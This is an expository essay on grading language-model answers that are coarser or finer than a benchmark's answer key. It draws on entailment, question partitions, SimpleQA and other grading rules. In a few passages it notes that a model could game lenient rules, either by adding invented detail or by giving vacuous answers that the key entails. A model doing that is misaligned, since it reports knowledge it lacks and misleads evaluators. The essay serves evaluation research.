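# Scoring answers that are more or less specific than the answer key

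## How an answer can differ from the answer key in detail

Researchers test what a language model knows by asking it questions and marking its replies. Marking is trivial in a multiple-choice test. When the model answers in its own words, researchers usually compare each reply with a reference answer written in advance, called the answer key, or key for short. The grader that makes the comparison may be a person, a program or another language model.

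A reply is harder to compare with the key when it gives more or less detail. Suppose the key to "When did the Suez Canal open?" is "1869". The reply "in the 1860s" is true but less specific than the key, while "17 November 1869" is more specific. Another reply might give the right year and add a remark about the ceremony. None of these replies rewords the key, and none contradicts it the way "1871" does.

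### From matching strings to comparing meaning

For many years programs did the marking by comparing characters. Under exact match, an answer counts as correct only if it is identical to one of the listed keys once the program has lower-cased both and dropped punctuation and articles. Token F1 is more lenient. It treats key and answer as bags of words and computes

F1 = 2 × (words in common) ÷ (words in the key + words in the answer).

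Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) compared exact match with human judgement in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They collected 1,490 distinct answers from twelve systems to 301 questions from a popular benchmark, and judged each answer by hand. OpenAI's InstructGPT, answering without sample questions, scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human marking. Human marking also changed the ranking, placing a version of InstructGPT that was given examples first above the system that led under exact match.

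Of the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match had missed, about half (50.3%) meant the same as the answer key but were worded differently, such as "1995" and "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". A further 15.0% differed from the key in level of detail. For example, both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" answer the question of when the fiftieth star joined the United States flag. The true share of such cases is probably higher than 15.0%, because the categories for equivalent answers also included pairs like "citizens" and "ordinary citizens", or "1524" and "the 16th century", which do not strictly mean the same thing.

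Counting shared words does not solve the problem. In an example from *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022), the question asks what is typical of the weather in Southern California besides sunny days. The key is "infrequent rain" and the answer is "rain". F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 1), or 0.67, although the missing adjective is essential. F1 also stays the same if the key and answer are swapped, so it cannot show whether the answer omitted or added something. Bulian and colleagues argue that marking is asymmetric in this respect. Marking also depends on the question. For example, "secondary school" can stand for "secondary school teachers" only because the question was about teachers.

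Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that string matching suffices when a question has a single correct response, but ordinary language nearly always allows many. They instead show a second language model the question, the key and the answer, and ask it whether the answer matches the key. On a mathematics benchmark, a grader with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed with a rule-based check at 0.97 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement. On two benchmarks with answers in prose, recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

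That result applies to only part of this problem. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions specific enough to have a unique answer, which removed more than half of them, and did not study what happens when a model gives a vague answer or several answers at once. A grader can be excellent at recognising paraphrases without having a settled rule for scoring a vague answer such as "in the 1860s".

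### Propositions as sets of possible situations

A short answer and a short key both have to become full statements before anyone can compare them. For example, "1869" is only a number, but together with the question it becomes "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", which can be true or false. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) automate this step by having a small language model rewrite each pair of question and answer as a declarative sentence before the comparison.

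A standard way to compare propositions comes from philosophy. *Possible Worlds* (Stalnaker, 1976) defends an analysis of propositions in terms of possible worlds, or ways things might have been. A proposition is then the set of possible situations in which it is true. The proposition that the canal opened in 1869 contains the situations where it opened on 17 November 1869 or in March of that year, and excludes those where digging continued until 1871 or nobody dug a canal.

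Write [A] for the set of situations in which A is true. Then:

- A **entails** B if B must be true whenever A is true. Every situation in [A] is also in [B].
- A **contradicts** B if they cannot both be true. [A] and [B] have no situation in common.
- A and B are **logically independent** if the truth or falsity of one leaves the other open. There are situations in which both are true, situations in which only A is, situations in which only B is, and situations in which neither is.

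If A and B entail each other, they are equivalent. Many logicians call two answers contradictory only if exactly one of them must be true. "1869" and "1871" fail that test, since the canal might have opened in 1870, but for marking it is enough that they cannot both be true. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) sorts pairs of answers to the same question along these lines: equivalent, first implies second, second implies first, contradictory, and neutral for all other pairs.

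In practice, whether one answer entails another depends on background facts. Kamalloo and colleagues discuss a question about where an American football game takes place, and they accept both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida". The first answer entails the second only if the grader takes the stadium's location as given, since the stadium could have been built in another city. Graders routinely assume such facts, which is harmless as long as they don't assume the fact being asked about. If a grader also took the exact day the Suez Canal opened as given, "1869" would entail "17 November 1869", and the two answers would count as equally specific.

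This analysis fails for mathematics. It implies, as Stalnaker accepts, that propositions true in exactly the same situations are the same proposition. That is the right result for paraphrases. But "the tenth prime number is 29" and "the tenth prime number lies between 20 and 30" are both true in every possible situation, so the analysis treats them as equivalent, although the second tells the reader less. Philosophers call concepts that distinguish such contents hyperintensional (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hyperintensionality*, 2021). For dates, places and people, the simpler analysis is good enough.

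### Eight answers to one question

Judging which answers about the canal are true requires some history. Van Dijk's *Steam istmus canals* recounts that on 17 November 1869 the French imperial yacht L'Aigle led a procession of ships and became the first vessel to sail the canal. Empress Eugénie, the wife of Napoleon III, was on board. The French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps created the company that built the canal, and at first French investors held half its stock and Egypt's ruler held most of the rest. *The Suez canal*, an online history by the French national library (BnF), describes Britain as hostile to the project until the opening. Britain bought Egypt's 44% interest only in 1875, and that purchase may be why a British builder sounds plausible.

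Four terms describe how an answer can differ from the key. A **coarser answer** is entailed by the key but does not entail it. A **finer answer** entails the key and adds detail on the same point. A **surplus claim** is anything in an answer that the key does not entail, whether it is finer detail or a separate fact. An **overcomplete answer** contains the key's content and surplus claims. Every finer answer is therefore overcomplete, but an overcomplete answer need not be finer, because its surplus claims may be about something else.

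| Answer | Does it entail the key "1869"? | Does the key entail it? | Kind of answer | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the 1860s" | No | Yes | Coarser | Yes |
| "17 November 1869" | Yes | No | Finer | Yes |
| "17 March 1869" | Yes | No | Finer | No |
| "1869, with Empress Eugénie present" | Yes | No | Overcomplete, with a separate fact | Yes |
| "1869, built by a British company" | Yes | No | Overcomplete, with a separate claim | No |
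| "1869 or 1870" | No | Yes | Coarser, and a hedge | Yes |
| "probably 1869" | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading | Hedge | Depends on the reading |
| "1871" | No | No, they contradict | Incompatible with the key | No |

Two of the answers are hedges, meaning that their wording signals doubt or leaves several candidates open. "1869 or 1870" is true if the canal opened in either year, so it is true whenever the key, "1869", is true and in some other cases too. Logically, it is less specific than the key in the same way as "in the 1860s", though the two answers may sound different.

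"Probably 1869" is harder to classify because it can be read in two ways. "Probably" may only express how confident the speaker is in "1869", in which case the answer has the same content as the key and the two are equivalent. Or the whole phrase may be a claim that what the speaker knows makes 1869 likely. That claim could be true even if the canal had opened in 1871, and false even though it opened in 1869, so on this reading the answer is logically independent of the key. The set picture does not determine which reading is correct.

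### Finer detail and separate facts

Four of the eight answers (both full dates, the remark about Eugénie and the remark about a British company) entail the key, "1869", but don't follow from it. Entailment alone therefore can't distinguish a more exact date from trivia.

What tells them apart is the question. "When did the canal open?" sorts the possible situations by the date of the opening. "In the 1860s" leaves 3,653 days open, "1869" leaves 365, and "17 November 1869" leaves one. "1869, with Empress Eugénie present" still leaves all 365. It merely strikes out, for each day, the situations in which she stayed at home. So an addition is finer detail if it reduces the range of possible answers to the question asked, and a separate fact if it leaves that range as it was. (Whether a question about "when" wants a day at all depends on the precision it calls for.)

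The simpler test of whether an addition can stand on its own as a sentence does not reliably distinguish a separate fact from a more precise answer. "Empress Eugénie was present" passes the test, but so does "the canal opened on a 17 November", which is part of the date even though it is independent of the year.

Grading instructions do not always make this distinction clearly. In *SanSi* (2026), a language-model grader picks one of four labels. "Correct" is for answers that match the key or are equivalent to it, even if they include extra words that only add detail. "Partial" is for answers that are incomplete, or broader or narrower than the key. "Hedged" is for answers that give several candidates, one of which is right, and "wrong" is for everything else. If the key is a year, a full date in that year could be labeled "partial" because it is narrower than the key, or "correct" because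 it gives the right year and adds detail.

### What a true key guarantees

If the key is true, the actual situation is in the key's set. A coarser answer has a larger set that includes all of the key's, so the actual situation is in that set too. The coarser answer must therefore be true, and a grader can conclude this without looking anything up.

An answer more specific than the key is true in only some of the situations where the key is true, so it can be false even when the key is correct. If the key is "1869", 365 answers name a day in that year. All of them entail the key, but if the canal opened on a single day, 364 are false, and the key doesn't show which one is true. Nor does the key settle separate facts, such as the builder's nationality, since "1869" is equally compatible with a British builder and a French one.

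*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) argues for answer keys that list several levels of detail, and gives a real example. Asked when Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT answered 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958 on different tries. He was born on 1 December 1958, so all three dates are false, although each entails the true but less specific answer "1958".

If the key is false, any more specific answer that entails it is also false, but a less specific answer may be true. For example, if a benchmark had listed "1868" for the canal, every day in 1868 would be a false answer, but "in the 1860s" would still be true. Kamalloo and colleagues found one false key that named the K'iche' as Mexico's largest ethnic group.

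Adding detail to a true answer key can make it false, but leaving detail out cannot. A rubric can easily blur this difference. *SAGE-QA* (2026), a scheme for re-judging answers that fail exact match, puts a meaningful omission and a meaningful addition in the same band of scores.

Results from Yotkova and colleagues suggest that a grader with only the answer key has trouble telling accurate additions from false ones. Their taxonomy separates correct answers with accurate additions from correct answers with false ones, and their metric compares the key's statement with the answer's in both directions. The metric ranked an exact answer above an invalid one about 98% of the time, but it ranked an answer with accurate additions above one with false additions only about 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The improvement over guessing presumably comes from general knowledge in the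 underlying language model, or from additions that happen to conflict with the key.

Checking a more specific answer against another source can raise a further difficulty, because the extra detail may depend on something the key left undecided. Despite the date in its title, *Inauguration ceremony of the Suez Canal at Port Said, 17 November 1869* puts the ceremony on the day before L'Aigle entered the canal on the 17th. The opening date is therefore 16 November if the ceremony counts as the opening and 17 November if the first passage does, and the key "1869" is compatible with both.

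## How specific an answer the question calls for

"In the 1860s" is a poor answer to "On what date did the Suez Canal open?" but a complete answer to "In which decade did the Suez Canal open?" A grader therefore has to consider how much detail the question called for, because the answer and the key alone don't show whether a difference in detail matters.

### Questions as divisions of the possibilities

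Groenendijk and Stokhof's *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (1984) treats a question as a partition of the possible situations, which divides them into cells that do not overlap and together include every situation. Two situations belong to the same cell if the question has the same true answer in both, so each cell corresponds to one possible complete answer. A yes/no question has two cells. "Which of these three ships sailed through the canal that day?" has eight, one for each combination from none to all three. "In what year did the canal open?" has one cell per year, plus one for the situations in which it never opened.

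Anyone who answers "on what date" has also answered "in what year", because each date falls in only one year. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990), in *Partitioning Logical Space*, call this relation entailment between questions. A question Q entails a question R if every proposition that gives a true answer to Q also gives a true answer to R. "On what date" entails "in what year", which entails "in which decade", but neither entailment holds in reverse.

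An answer is complete if it leaves one cell open, and partial if it rules out some cells but leaves more than one open. The table shows how many cells each of four true answers leaves open for each of the three questions.

| Answer | "In which decade?" | "In what year?" | "On what date?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the 1860s" | 1 | 10 | 3,653 |
| "1869 or 1870" | 2 | 2 | 730 |
| "1869" | 1 | 1 | 365 |
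| "17 November 1869" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"1869 or 1870" covers a much shorter period than "in the 1860s", but it is a worse answer to the decade question because the two years belong to different decades. The width of an answer matters less than where it falls among the question's cells. "17 November 1869" is no better than "1869" as an answer to the year question, because both fall within the same cell. The day and month, like Empress Eugénie's presence, are not part of what was asked.

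A yes/no question has only two cells, so any answer that rules one out settles the question, and a partial answer is impossible. Groenendijk and Stokhof were not satisfied with this result. "It did if the guidebook is right" seems helpful as a reply to "Did the canal open in 1869?", although it excludes neither yes nor no. They call such replies indirect answers, which help by pointing the questioner to a second question that may be easier to settle.

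Groenendijk and Stokhof also rank true answers. An answer that rules out more cells is better, and between two that do equally well, the one with less additional information is better. For "in what year", "1869" is therefore better than "17 November 1869", but for "on what date" the full date is better. They connect this ranking with the conversational maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. In marking, too little information is a more serious fault than too much, because it leaves the question open, whereas an answer with extra information still settles it if the extra information is true.

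How specific an answer needs to be depends on what the questioner already knows. For someone who knows the opening was in either 1859 or 1869, "in the 1860s" fully answers the question of which year it was. Benchmark questions have no real questioner, so the question writer has to imagine one, usually someone who knows nothing relevant.

The partition account also assumes that complete answers exclude one another. "What is an example of a ship in the opening procession?" has several good answers that are true together, so they can't be separate cells of a partition. In *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, Ciardelli (2017) equates the meaning of a question with the conditions under which it is resolved, and argues that this keeps the elegance of the partition theory while covering more kinds of question. Either account works equally well for "in what year" questions.

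### A bare "when" or "where"

The question "When did the Suez Canal open?" does not specify whether the answer should be a decade, a year or a day. In his 1985 paper on granularity, the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs proposed that people reason about the world at a level of detail that suits their purpose, and treat two things as the same if the differences between them don't matter for that purpose. Someone sketching a timeline of the nineteenth century can treat all the days of 1869 alike, but someone planning an anniversary ceremony needs to know the exact day. Grice's maxim also depends on purpose, because how much information an exchange requires depends on what it is for, and benchmark questions usually come without a purpose.

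In practice, the answer key sets how specific an answer must be. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapts marking rules from two American sources, the quiz-bowl organiser NAQT and the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Under these rules, "Europe" is a wrong answer to "Where is the Eiffel Tower located?" if the key is "France", but acceptable if the key is "Europe". "2021" is a wrong answer to when Joe Biden became president if the key is "Jan 20, 2021". A full date in August 2009 is an acceptable answer to when a politician launched a policy if the key is "2009".

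Both of those questions use "when" without specifying a level of detail, so the key sets the minimum. That minimum depends on how much detail the question writer happened to include. If the key to the canal question were "17 November 1869", the answer "1869" would be marked wrong, although the model's knowledge would be the same.

People disagree about whether an answer broader than the key is good enough. A *Jeopardy!* clue asked for the type of fibre-optic instrument with which a surgeon might look inside you. The key was "laparoscope", and a contestant said "endoscope", the broader category. The answer was first ruled incorrect and later correct, since nothing in the clue restricted the instrument to the abdomen. Yet in a worked example from Li and colleagues, where the question is what flattened a man's hand and the key is "a boulder", "a rock" is incorrect because a rock can be any size.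 Both answers name a broader category than the key, so a general rule about less detail can't explain the different verdicts. One can defend them by saying that size matters in the question about the hand, but that judgement comes from the question itself and common sense.

PEDANTS is a small classifier trained to make such judgements. It predicts the type of question ("who", "when" and so on) and which of seven rules applies, then combines those predictions with measures of word overlap to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. Li and colleagues generated part of its training data with OpenAI's GPT-4, whose judgements differed from people's most often on exact numbers and dates. For example, it often treated "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent. When the researchers checked 300 further examples by hand, mainly of this kind, they changed 180 of the judgements and discarded 65 examples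 as invalid. GPT-4 is an old model, so current graders may do better.

In live quiz bowl, the moderator can prompt a player for more if an answer is correct but not specific enough. If the answer is 1869 and a player says "in the 1860s", the prompt can show whether the player didn't know the year or just didn't mention it, which a single written answer can't do. None of the seven rules in PEDANTS reproduces this prompt, since the program marks finished answers.

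### Writing the precision into the question

Benchmark designers can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking more exact questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Question writers were told to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". They also could not ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would answer it. They had to ask "which city" or "which company". A language model screened the drafts for violations, such as missing units, and the team sent faulty questions back for revision.

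Under these rules the canal question becomes "In what year did the Suez Canal open?", which makes clear that the answer should be a year. People still sometimes answer at the wrong level. Wei and colleagues had another person answer each of 1,000 finished questions. Excluding the automatic grader's mistakes, 41 answers were wrong, and seven of those were incomplete, such as a year alone when the question asked for month and year. These people were citing sources, so they probably left out the month by oversight, not because they didn't know it. A model that makes the same mistake also loses the mark, so its score partly reflects how carefully it reads the question.

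Questions that call for longer answers need similar care. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how the UK's AI Security Institute writes questions whose answers are typically 100 to 400 words long. If the grading guidance requires at least two items from a list of five, the question must ask for two. The institute revises questions and guidance together, usually over two or three rounds of trial answers, and treats difficulty in grading those answers as a sign that the guidance needs work.

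### Keys that say too much or too little

Even when a question makes clear how specific the answer should be, the answer key may not match. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and corrected errors. Some questions asked for a month and year, or for a full date, but had keys that were too specific or not specific enough. The researchers checked the sources and corrected these keys.

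A key that is more specific than the question calls for can cause a grader to reject correct answers, while one that is less specific can cause it to accept wrong ones. Suppose the question is "In what year did the canal open?" and the key is "17 November 1869". A grader that insists on the whole key will reject "1869", which is a complete answer. Now suppose the question is "On what date did the canal open?" and the key is "1869". A grader that accepts any answer containing the key will accept every date in that year, right or wrong. The first key can be fixed by deleting the day and month, but fixing the second requires research to find the full date.

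Other keys include correct details that the question did not ask for. Haas and colleagues give the example "What city is OpenAI headquartered in?", with the key "San Francisco, California". They instruct the grader to accept "San Francisco" because they consider the state clear from the question. The question divides possible answers by city, so "California" either helps to identify which San Francisco is meant (other places share the name) or adds nothing.

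A second example asks in which episode two characters of a television series marry, and the key gives both the episode's number and its title, "White Wedding". The grader should accept either one. Number and title are logically independent, since the producers could have given that title to another episode, but each identifies the right episode for anyone who has the episode list. Groenendijk and Stokhof allowed for such answers by tying answers to the questioner's information. On their account, two descriptions that differ in meaning can serve equally well if the questioner knows that they refer to the same thing.

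With such instructions, the grader has to work out which part of the key matters. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend leaving the other parts out of the key. If the question asks for the name of the current British prime minister, the guidance should give the name and not the date of the election, because an automated grader may otherwise give only partial credit, or none, to an answer that names the right person. Their approach is safer for new questions, but for an existing benchmark with thousands of keys, instructing the grader takes much less work than editing the keys.

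### Round numbers

Numerical answers are harder still to score, because a speaker may not mean a number exactly. Suppose the key gives a tunnel's length as "24.8 km" and the answer is "25 km". If both numbers are exact, they contradict each other. If the answer is rounded to the nearest kilometre, it covers every length from 24.5 to 25.5 km, so it is true but less specific than the key.

Linguists disagree about what happens when people accept such answers. Manfred Krifka has argued that hearers tend to take round numbers as approximate, so that "25 km" conveys a range. In Peter Lasersohn's account of loose talk, the meaning stays exact. "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is strictly false if she arrived a few seconds later, but it is close enough to the truth for most purposes, and a word like "exactly" reduces how far off it can be. A grader in the tunnel case could accept the answer on either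 view, but on Lasersohn's it would be a false answer that is close enough, rather than a true but less specific one.

The range a rounded number covers is also ambiguous. "25" might be rounded to the nearest whole number or to the nearest five, and in the second case it covers 22.5 to 27.5. The range for one rounded number also doesn't always fit inside the range for another. A key of "24.5", rounded to one decimal place, covers 24.45 to 24.55. Part of that is below 24.5, where the range for "25" to the nearest whole number starts, so the key neither entails the answer nor contradicts it.

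SimpleQA's original instructions told the grader to check numbers to the last significant figure of the key. Haas and colleagues replaced this with a range stated in each key. For example, "8,282" United Nations volunteers became "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)". Small counts usually had to match exactly, medium-sized quantities had a margin of about 1%, and very large ones about 5%. On the same 1,073 questions, the change raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. (The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.)

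These ranges are wider than rounding requires. An answer of 8,333 to the question about volunteers counts as correct, though nobody would round 8,282 to 8,333. Another question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but the key accepts a range more than 200,000 visitors wide. One reason for such tolerance is that sources differ. The researchers kept numeric questions only if all the sources agreed with the original key to within 5%, and a model may have learned its figure from a different source than the one used for the key.

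A margin of error is not a coarser partition either, because its ranges can overlap and the cells of a partition can't. With a margin of 1%, 8,210 is close to 8,282, and 8,282 is close to 8,360, but 8,210 is not close to 8,360. Each range is centred on its own key, so the method gives good results only if that key is accurate.

The revised instructions still distinguish between a number and an explicit approximation. If the key is "120k" with a range from 118k to 122k, "100k" is incorrect, while "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted because they neither confirm nor contradict the key. A rough estimate written as "100k" is therefore marked incorrect because it lacks the word "around".

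A range in an answer key can also be the answer itself. Li and colleagues mark "18 feet" as incorrect for the question "How tall can a giraffe grow?", whose key is "16-20 feet", because the answer has to be a range. A grader that treated the range as a margin of error would accept "18 feet".

### Assessors who disagreed about detail

The problem is older than language models. The question-answering track of TREC-8, a 1999 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, was the first large-scale test of systems that answered questions on any subject. Voorhees and Tice's *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* reports that the track's human assessors had legitimate differences of opinion about whether a response answered the question. A NIST slide, *QA Judgments*, lists points on which they differed, including the granularity of names and dates and the context they assumed.

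Comparisons between the systems nevertheless remained stable. An assessor who accepts a bare year does so for every system, so all the scores rise together and the ranking need not change. This assumes that the systems give similarly detailed answers. The TREC-8 systems returned short extracts from documents, mostly news stories, so the journalists who wrote them largely determined the level of detail. A language model composes its own answer and can say "in the 1860s" when it is unsure of the year. If one model does this often and another rarely, a lenient assessor and a strict one could rank them differently, so the stability at TREC-8 is only weak evidence that rankings of such models would be stable.

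## Scoring by one-way entailment

Under the one-way entailment rule, an answer A is correct if and only if it entails the key K, which means that every situation in [A] is also in [K]. A correct answer can therefore contain more information than the key, but it must include all the information in the key.

Four of the eight answers about the canal clearly pass: both full dates, the remark about Eugénie and the remark about a British company. "Probably 1869" passes if "probably" only expresses confidence. "In the 1860s", "1869 or 1870" and "1871" all fail, so two true answers get the same mark as a false one.

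An answer can be "correct" in this sense without being true. For example, "17 March 1869" is false but passes. A true answer can also fail, as "in the 1860s" does. But if the key settles the question, leaving only one cell of the question's partition open, then any consistent answer that passes also settles it, because it entails the key.

### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 benchmark, uses the best-known version of this rule and adds a third grade. Wei and colleagues grade an answer as correct if it fully contains the reference answer without contradicting it. They grade it as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged, and as "not attempted" if it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it.

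The example question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the key is "Wout Weghorst". An answer that adds the minutes of his two goals is correct, and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. "I don't know the answer to that question" and advice to look it up on the internet both count as not attempted.

| Answer | One-way rule | SimpleQA's grade |
|---|---|---|
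| "in the 1860s" | Not correct | Not attempted |
| "17 November 1869" | Correct | Correct |
| "17 March 1869" | Correct | Correct, unless the grader knows better |
| "1869, with Empress Eugénie present" | Correct | Correct |
| "1869, built by a British company" | Correct | Correct, unless the grader knows better |
| "1869 or 1870" | Not correct | Incorrect, judging by similar examples in the instructions |
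| "probably 1869" | Depends on the reading | Correct |
| "1871" | Not correct | Incorrect |

"In the 1860s" neither contains "1869" nor contradicts it, so it gets the same grade as "I don't know". The instructions for SimpleQA's automatic grader include a similar example, in which a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children. It replies that he has two, that one is Malia and that it isn't sure about the other. This answer counts as not attempted, although it gives one of the two names in the key.

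SimpleQA's F-score is 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n), where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number of questions not attempted. Suppose a model gives the right year for 40 questions out of 100 and the right decade for the other 60. The decades count as not attempted, so its F-score is 80 ÷ 140, or 57%, the same as if it had said "I don't know" 60 times. If it had given 60 wrong years instead, its F-score would be 80 ÷ 200, or 40%.

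The published results do not separate vague answers from abstentions. Among 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35.0% of the questions unattempted, o1-preview 9.2% and GPT-4o 1.0%. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that its o1 models may leave more questions unattempted than its GPT-4o models because they can recognise when they don't know the answer. That is plausible, but a model that often gave a decade when asked for a year would produce the same figures.

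The answer "Malia" alone counts as incorrect, unlike the longer answer about Malia. This is probably because people take a list of names to be complete, so "Malia" suggests an only child, which conflicts with the key "Malia and Sasha". Under the instructions, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is also incorrect, and rejecting it requires the same reading. Otherwise it would entail the key, and the one-way rule would accept it.

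### Instructions that blur the direction

Later grading instructions are not always as clear about which way the entailment should run. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests whether models answer a question equally well on its own and as one of five parts of a longer query. Its grading instructions include a rule for each direction. An answer more specific than the key, such as "Labrador Retriever dog" for "dog", can be correct if it answers the question accurately and introduces no inaccuracies. A more general answer can be correct only if it answers the question, introduces no inaccuracies and does not change the core facts.

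The condition about inaccuracies matters only when the answer is more specific than the key. To apply it, the grader must know something that the key does not contain. A more general answer always meets the condition, because nothing that follows from a true key can be inaccurate. The grader then only has to decide whether it "still" answers the question.

Another clause allows "correct vagueness". In one of its examples, the question asks what a geometric shape must be divided into to be symmetric, the key is "Two or more identical pieces", and the grader should accept "two halves". That answer is vaguer than the key because halves need not be identical, but also more specific because there must be two of them, so neither entails the other. The instructions also state that historical and scientific questions often have only one correct answer, and that the grader should then accept only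 a close match. "In the 1860s" would probably fail under that rule, though a lenient grader could accept it under the vagueness clause.

This affects what the study measures. If a model says "1869" when asked directly and "in the 1860s" in the longer answer, only a strict grader records a factual inconsistency.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter formula, in which an answer is correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the correct answer. "Implies" is the one-way rule. "Covers" could mean that the answer includes everything in the key, which is the same direction, or that it gives a range containing the key, which is the opposite direction. Any other attempt is incorrect, and the grader may use "not attempted" only for empty answers and abstentions. "In the 1860s" is therefore either correct or incorrect, depending on how the grader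 understands "covers", whereas SimpleQA gives it neither grade.

### False details, contradictions and long lists

"17 March 1869" passes the one-way rule because the key doesn't specify a day. As an answer to "In what year did the canal open?", it has the right year but the wrong date. It should count if the score measures how often a model knows the year, but not if the score measures how often the model's statements are true. The rule also does nothing to discourage invention, since a model that added a random day to every year it knew would score the same as one that gave only the years.

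If A entails K, then "A and B" also entails K for any B, including one that contradicts A. Suppose the answer is "It first opened in 1871. It first opened in 1492." No situation makes both sentences true, so [A] is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set. The answer therefore entails "1869", along with every other key. Logicians call this law explosion. *Logical Content and Its Malcontents* (Miller, 2023) mentions that some logics, called paraconsistent, restrict it. A simpler remedy is to add a consistency clause, so that an answer is correct if and only if it entails the key and is true in at least one possible situation.

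In theory, SimpleQA's condition that the answer must not contradict the key adds nothing to the entailment requirement unless the answer contradicts itself. If every situation in [A] is in [K], and A also contradicts K, then [A] must be empty, which means A is self-contradictory.

In practice the two conditions can lead to different marks, because a grader reads sentences rather than computing sets of possible situations. The answer "1869, which is a prime number" cannot be true in any possible situation, since 1869 is 3 × 7 × 89, so it fails a strict consistency clause. A grader following SimpleQA's definitions would see that the answer contains the key and does not contradict it, and would probably mark it correct. That seems the better result, because the mistake about primes has no bearing on when the canal opened.

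Even a consistent answer can pass by asserting a great deal. This is difficult with dates, because the canal can have first opened in only one year, but it is easy when several claims can be true together. Suppose the question is "Who was one of the passengers on L'Aigle?" and the key is "Empress Eugénie". An answer that lists every monarch and consort in Europe as a passenger is consistent and entails the key, although whoever gave it clearly didn't know who was on board.

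Long answers are also more likely to contain something false. If an answer makes twenty independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The one-way rule gives the answer full marks as long as its claims entail the key. Catching false claims requires a separate check of what the answer adds to the key.

### Negation reverses the order

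Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so the one-way rule can't be applied to negative statements by asking which of two phrases is more specific. "The canal opened on 17 November 1869" entails "the canal opened in 1869", but "the canal did not open in 1869" entails "the canal did not open on 17 November 1869". In general, if A entails B, then "not B" entails "not A", because A is false in every situation where B is false.

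The same thing happens with time limits. "A ship passed before 1869" entails "a ship passed before 1870". With "no ship", the entailment is reversed, because ruling out the longer period also rules out the shorter one. If the key is "no ship passed before 1869", the answer "no ship passed before 1870" entails it and is marked correct. But that answer is false, because L'Aigle sailed through in November 1869.

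The negative word may also be in the question, where a grader who compares only the short answers will miss it. Suppose the question is "Which animals were not allowed on the ship?" and the key is "dogs". "Labradors" looks like a more specific answer, and a grader who remembers the example from ul Islam and colleagues might accept it. But a ban on Labradors does not entail a ban on dogs, since poodles might have been allowed, so the answer is coarser than the key and the one-way rule rejects it.

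"Every" has a similar effect, since "every ship paid a toll" entails "every steamship paid a toll". The safe procedure is to compare full statements, as Yao and Barbosa do using GPT-3.5 in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (2024).

### The reverse rule

Someone who thinks "in the 1860s" deserves credit might reverse the rule and count an answer as correct if and only if the key entails it. This accepts "in the 1860s" and "1869 or 1870", and rejects "1871", both full dates, and the two answers with remarks about Eugénie and the builder. The main advantage of the reverse rule is that it never accepts a false answer if the key is true.

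This rule accepts any answer that the key entails, however little information the answer contains. The key "1869" entails "some time after the year 1000" and even "either the canal has opened or it hasn't". A model that answered every question this way would get full marks without any relevant information. The rule also accepts "1869 or 1969". The exact date of the opening would fail, because the key gives only the year and doesn't entail it.

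Yao and Barbosa accept an answer if it entails the key, which they call "superior", or if the key entails it, which they call "inferior". For example, when the question is where the television show *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed and the key is "Oak Island", they accept both "Nova Scotia, Canada" and an answer that names the island and says where it is. On ChatGPT's answers to questions from the benchmark NaturalQuestions, this rule agreed with human judgement 88.9% of the time, compared with 82.2% when GPT-3.5 judged the answers directly. They also rank answers in a hierarchy, with superior answers above inferior ones, and in nearly all of their tests people were more likely to accept answers that ranked higher.

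The agreement is some evidence that people accept many coarser answers. But the systems in this study were meant to answer the questions, and presumably they seldom gave answers as empty as "some time after the year 1000". A model trained to score well under the rule might learn to give such answers.

A limit on the number of years an answer leaves open would exclude "some time after the year 1000". But any limit that allows "in the 1860s", which leaves ten years open, would also allow "1869 or 1969", which leaves only two. If something is wrong with "1869 or 1969", it must be that 1969 has nothing to do with what the key says.

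### Parts of content and mere consequences

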